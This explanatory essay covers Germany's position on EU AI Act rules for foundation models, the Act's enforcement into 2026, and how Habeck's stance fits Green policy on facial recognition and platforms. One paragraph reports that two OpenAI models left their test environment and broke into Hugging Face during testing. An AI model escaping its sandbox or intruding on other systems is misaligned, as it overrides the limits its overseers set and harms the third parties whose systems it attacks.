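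Hacker had seen the emerging compromise differently in December. He said that, if the reports were right, the "fundamental opposition" of Germany, France and Italy to binding rules had failed, which he welcomed. But he expected the duties for ordinary models to be relatively harmless and thought them too weak.

The ministry's claim is strongest when the Act is compared with Parliament's text of June 2023, which would have required the developers of all foundation models to identify and reduce risks. It is harder to defend when the Act is compared with the Spanish draft of 5 November, which Germany had rejected. That draft already limited the lower tier's obligations to documentation and copyright, so the months of resistance changed little for most European developers. The opponents may have won a concession in the upper tier, where the Act does not contain the draft's general audit requirement.

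### From approval to enforcement

The duties for model developers have applied since 2 August 2025. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines. For models already on sale when the duties began, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

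The code of practice is the closest thing in the law to the self-regulation that the non-paper proposed. Independent experts wrote it with companies and other interested groups, and one chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model, much like a model card. A developer that follows the code can use it to show compliance, with less paperwork than other methods require, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). But a company that leaves the code still has the same legal duties, which addresses Hacker's objection about Twitter.

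The Commission announced the first 26 signatories of its AI code on 1 August 2025, as reported in Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). They included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, but Meta refused to sign. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright rules.

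Aleph Alpha did the reverse, telling the Commission that it would sign the transparency and copyright chapters but not the one on systemic risk, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models*. It no longer developed frontier models, so the extra tier of rules that Germany had opposed did not apply to it.

On 24 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises model developers, sent them its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The office also opened a channel for companies that build on a model to report its developer, an idea the three governments had included in their non-paper.

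By then, events had weakened the non-paper's central claim that the risks lie in applications. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The models did the damage during testing, before any customer had chosen a use for them, so a law about applications would hardly have applied to OpenAI.

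In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which The Future Society and others warned that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories wanted the EU to be able to check those declarations. Some self-regulation therefore remains in the binding rules.

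### What the next German government asked for

Friedrich Merz's government, which replaced Scholz's in May 2025, wanted to loosen the Act further. According to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*, in October 2025 it asked Brussels for a one-year delay to the high-risk rules, easier terms for small and medium-sized companies, and an end to the compulsory assessment of how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights. For models, it wanted criteria for systemic risk that went beyond computing power, but it did not ask for a return to the non-paper's approach.

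Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, took up Habeck's theme in the Bundestag in March 2026. He said Germany must build AI itself and not merely buy it (Wildberger 2026, *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*). But he also called safety "our moat", because customers in fields such as health care and public administration would pay for AI they could trust.

The EU adopted its simplification package, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to August 2028. Lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They also gave the Commission power to remove duties that duplicate existing product law, which could help the medical software firms that had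 complained to Hacker and colleagues. That power does not cover credit scoring, so it does not help banks such as N26.

Germany got the delay it wanted, and small and medium-sized companies got simpler rules for quality management. The package kept the assessment of fundamental rights, and the Commission is preparing a form for it. The lawmakers' explanation of the package includes no lighter duties for model developers and no new criteria for systemic risk. The package gives the AI Office sole charge of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The EU can now enforce the rules for models, which Habeck had resisted, but most of the rules for high-risk applications, which he had preferred, will not apply for another year.

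## Does his position fit with Green policy on digital rights?

Habeck's position fits Green policy better than it might appear from the dispute over foundation models. The party had promised to build up European AI, and before the 2021 election it called for risk-based rules on the use of AI but did not mention duties for model developers. The conflict with the party's programme was clearer on facial recognition, where Habeck's government defended police methods that the Greens had rejected.

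### What the party had promised

In their *Bundestagswahlprogramm 2021*, Die Grünen (2021) called for a risk-based European framework for the use of automated systems. They wanted clear rules on data quality, data protection and the traceability of results, so that authorities could control these systems and companies would have legal certainty. This is close to Habeck's call to regulate applications. But the Greens wrote the programme more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, so it does not establish what they would have wanted for foundation models.

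The Greens also promised special support for AI and other technologies to secure technological sovereignty, including state funds to attract private venture capital. They even wanted to support a European ecosystem for testing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. When Habeck called for European AI companies and more venture capital in 2023, he was repeating party policy. His warnings about over-regulation were less typical of the party. In 2021 the Greens had wanted to extend the single market's high standards, including those on data protection, because they believed these made companies more innovative.

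*Mehr Fortschritt wagen* (2021), the coalition agreement between the SPD, Bündnis 90/Die Grünen and the FDP, gave Habeck firmer support. The three parties backed the AI Act and a risk-based approach, promised to protect digital civil rights, and wanted to avoid regulating in advance in ways that would hold back innovation. They also wanted European law to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces.

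Die Grünen's programme for the 2024 European election covers AI in its section on digital sovereignty, just before a passage on using data "on the basis of rights" (Die Grünen, 2024). Delegates in Karlsruhe adopted the chapter on freedom, *Was Freiheit schützt* (Die Grünen, 2023), on 26 November 2023, eight days after news of the joint non-paper emerged.

Habeck then led the party into the 2025 federal election. In their election programme, Die Grünen called the AI Act an important foundation and wanted Germany to apply it uniformly and with as little bureaucracy as possible. They proposed a quick check to tell companies which risk category a use of AI fell into and which duties applied. This would have helped with the uncertainty that companies described to Hacker and colleagues later that year. In a shorter campaign agenda, written in the first person, Die Grünen (2025) promised less bureaucracy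 and a race to catch up in AI.

The Greens wanted simpler data protection procedures and more consistent supervision without lowering the level of protection. Habeck had asked for much the same balance in Meudon. Some Greens also linked data protection to independence from foreign suppliers. According to the Bundestag minutes of 15 November 2023, the Green MP Maik Außendorf asked the labour ministry how it would stop training data from AI projects in public administration from flowing to the United States, where different standards applied.

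Außendorf also asked whether open source played a part in those projects. In their 2025 programme, the Greens wanted the state to buy open-source software and build a government cloud that did not depend on a single supplier. Habeck was more guarded at the AI Safety Summit, where he called open source double-edged, but he was talking about security risks. A government can prefer open-source software for its own offices and still worry about attackers misusing a powerful open model.

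### Other Greens in late 2023

The Greens on the Bundestag's digital committee did not attack the economy ministry's line when it came up on 15 November. Tabea Rößner, the committee's chair, instead criticised a motion by the opposition Christian Democrats. She said they wanted uniform enforcement of the AI Act but no EU authority to carry it out, and had ignored biometric mass surveillance and sustainability. She also raised the concern that a recent American presidential order on AI would favour proprietary systems over open ones.

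Her colleague Tobias Bacherle asked how the many international talks on AI fitted together, and said the discussion was "unfortunately always a bit risk focused". That is close to Habeck's wish to mention opportunities first. Neither of them commented on foundation models, although the Christian Democrat Reinhard Brandl had just asked the government about them. Their silence does not prove that they agreed with Habeck, but it is not evidence of a split.

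Anna Christmann, a Green MP and Habeck's commissioner, played down the differences with the European Parliament, telling the committee that both sides wanted transparency rules for developers. The government had also pressed throughout the talks for "sandboxes", in which companies can try out AI under an authority's supervision. Habeck wanted the law to concentrate on risky applications. But when Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left party asked whether outside experts should have to check high-risk systems before sale, the strictest form of control, Christmann said the government still opposed this.

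Franziska Brantner, a Green and a junior minister under Habeck, welcomed the joint position with France and Italy. On her website, she called the agreement important for the EU and "also an important step" for the governing coalition. The Greens elected her co-leader a year later.

The Greens in the European Parliament were on the other side of the negotiations. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, was one of Parliament's negotiators, so his role required him to defend rules for foundation models that Habeck's ministry opposed. Negotiators represent their institution, so this alone is not evidence of a quarrel between the two men.

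### Live and later facial recognition

In 2021 the Greens rejected biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in public spaces. They wrote in *Demokratie und Bürgerrechte* (2021), a collection of arguments for campaigners, that the constitution set "crystal-clear" limits on facial recognition. The Scholz government took a narrower position on the AI Act. It wanted to ban real-time identification but let police analyse recordings later for a specific investigation.

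Habeck's ministry sent out the official defence of this position in the August 2023 reply to the Left party. The federal government said that Germany only wanted EU law not to rule out later identification, for example when police examine evidence. Any use in Germany would still need a legal basis compatible with the constitution.

The government denied breaking the coalition agreement, arguing that the parties had rejected biometric capture only "for surveillance purposes". This reading was selective, because the agreement also called for European law to exclude biometric recognition in public spaces, without limiting the exclusion to surveillance.

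In the digital committee, Domscheit-Berg asked when "later" began, and whether half a minute was enough. Malte Büttner, a justice ministry official, answered that identification no longer counted as real-time once the recording was complete, but that police could not get round the ban by treating each frame as a complete recording. Christmann thought the reason for the search mattered more than the delay. She said live identification amounted to mass surveillance without cause, whereas police analysing a recording would need a particular crime to investigate.

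Domscheit-Berg objected that having a specific reason for a search does not limit how many people it affects. Police could film every demonstration and market square, store the footage, and compare it with a database of offenders the next day. The search would target specific people, but the recordings would also include innocent people. She expected more cameras, more storage and a chilling effect, with people changing their behaviour because they might be watched. More than 30 non-governmental organisations had raised similar concerns in an open letter.

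Büttner conceded that the AI Act could not completely prevent this. He said it did not regulate video surveillance, and that Germany would require a judge's approval for later identification, depending on how serious the intrusion was. The Act was meant to stop live identification, which he called "hard enough".

Domscheit-Berg had the stronger argument. Software usually has to examine many other faces to find one suspect in footage of a crowd, so the difference between identifying one person and scanning everybody is smaller than the officials suggested. A judge can limit how often police search the footage, but that does not limit how much they record. Büttner was right that a product law cannot settle every question of policing, but the government had chosen to keep later identification possible when it could have supported a European ban.

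It did not get a complete ban on live identification either. AlgorithmWatch's *Offener Brief* (2024), an open letter to the Bundestag on the day Parliament passed the Act, criticised its extensive exceptions for police and security authorities, which the signatories feared would encourage more surveillance across Europe. The argument continued in 2026, when a paper before the Bundestag warned that permitting remote biometric identification would end the right to anonymity in public.

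Neither the August reply nor the committee minutes contain Habeck's own reasoning on biometrics, so it is unclear whether he would have chosen this policy himself.

By the 2025 election, the Greens' wording was closer to Christmann's. In their programme, they rejected biometric capture in public as an example of mass surveillance without cause, which arguably leaves room for searches with a cause. They also wanted police to make more use of AI to link data they had lawfully collected, subject to data protection rules and regular audits.

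### Platforms, X and Elon Musk

Habeck was much more willing to regulate large online platforms than AI models. In 2021 the Greens called for an ambitious version of the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that restricts the most powerful platforms. They wanted to require dominant companies to make their services work with competitors' services, and to let authorities break up companies that had become too powerful, even if those companies had not abused their position.

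Habeck's ministry achieved part of this through an amendment to German competition law, which took effect in November 2023. The amendment allows the Federal Cartel Office to act against lasting disruptions of competition without proving an offence, and to break up companies as a last resort. The office can also investigate breaches of the Digital Markets Act, although the Commission remains in charge of enforcing it. Germany opposed binding rules for foundation models in the same month that the amendment took effect.

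Habeck sharpened his tone after Elon Musk, the owner of the social network X, backed the far-right AfD before the 2025 election. In an interview with *Der Spiegel* that January, he said, "Hands off our democracy, Mr Musk." He argued that Musk was strengthening those who weaken Europe, and that a weak Europe suited people who saw regulation as an unreasonable limit on their power. Habeck had mostly presented regulation as a possible burden on European companies in the debate about AI models, but in this interview he treated it as something a strong Europe needed to defend.

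The programme he ran on contained the corresponding demands. The Greens wanted bodies independent of the government to consistently enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU law on illegal content and other risks on online platforms. They wanted social networks to use algorithms that offer people varied information. They also wanted to stop owners of very large platforms from getting round the limits on party donations, and to set "clear limits" on one individual's influence. The party would use competition law to keep platform companies from extending their power into other businesses, such as finance.

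Greens outside Habeck's circle also connected platform power with technological sovereignty. In a January 2025 debate in the Baden-Württemberg state parliament, a Green speaker complained that American technology billionaires had uncontrolled access to their president (Grüne im Landtag Baden-Württemberg, *Plenarrede AD „Europe United“*, 2025). The speaker pointed out that Europe lacked major chipmakers and large data-centre operators, and wanted it to build up its research and industry while protecting people's safety and fundamental rights.

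### Strict on platforms, light on models

These positions are compatible if Habeck wanted strict rules for dominant companies and harmful uses, but light ones for developers still trying to compete. The Digital Markets Act applies only to the most powerful platforms, and the Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on the largest ones. Neither places much of a burden on a start-up like Aleph Alpha. European AI developers could also give customers an alternative to the American companies whose power Habeck wanted to limit.

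This reading works well for platforms, but less well for harmful uses of AI. In its August 2023 reply, the government said it was seeking rights for people affected by AI, which product law does not normally provide. But it also defended retrospective facial recognition, and Christmann opposed compulsory outside checks on high-risk systems.

This reading also makes it harder to explain why Germany rejected the two-tier approach to foundation models. Like the EU's platform laws, that approach would have put the heaviest duties on a few leading providers. A politician who supports extra duties for the largest platforms needs a specific reason to oppose them for the most capable models. One such reason is the worry that customers would trust smaller developers less, but that worry would apply to small platforms too.

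The companies that run platforms often develop AI models too. Google and Meta develop foundation models, and Musk controls xAI as well as X. Lighter rules for models would have helped some of the companies that Habeck wanted to restrain elsewhere.

A further objection is that the way a developer builds a model can harm people's rights. The Greens laid the basis for this argument in their own 2021 programme, where they wrote that data-driven systems are not neutral, because they are a product of their data and can therefore discriminate. Wachter's comparison with a contaminated spring suggests that an employer that sorts job applications with a biased model cannot remove the bias at its source. Training a model may also violate people's privacy.

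Habeck's defenders could reply that EU data protection law already applies when developers train models on personal data. The non-paper's model cards could also have included the results of bias studies. But data protection law does not require developers to test a model for every kind of discrimination, and under the non-paper, employers would have learned of a bias only if the developer had looked for it and reported it honestly.
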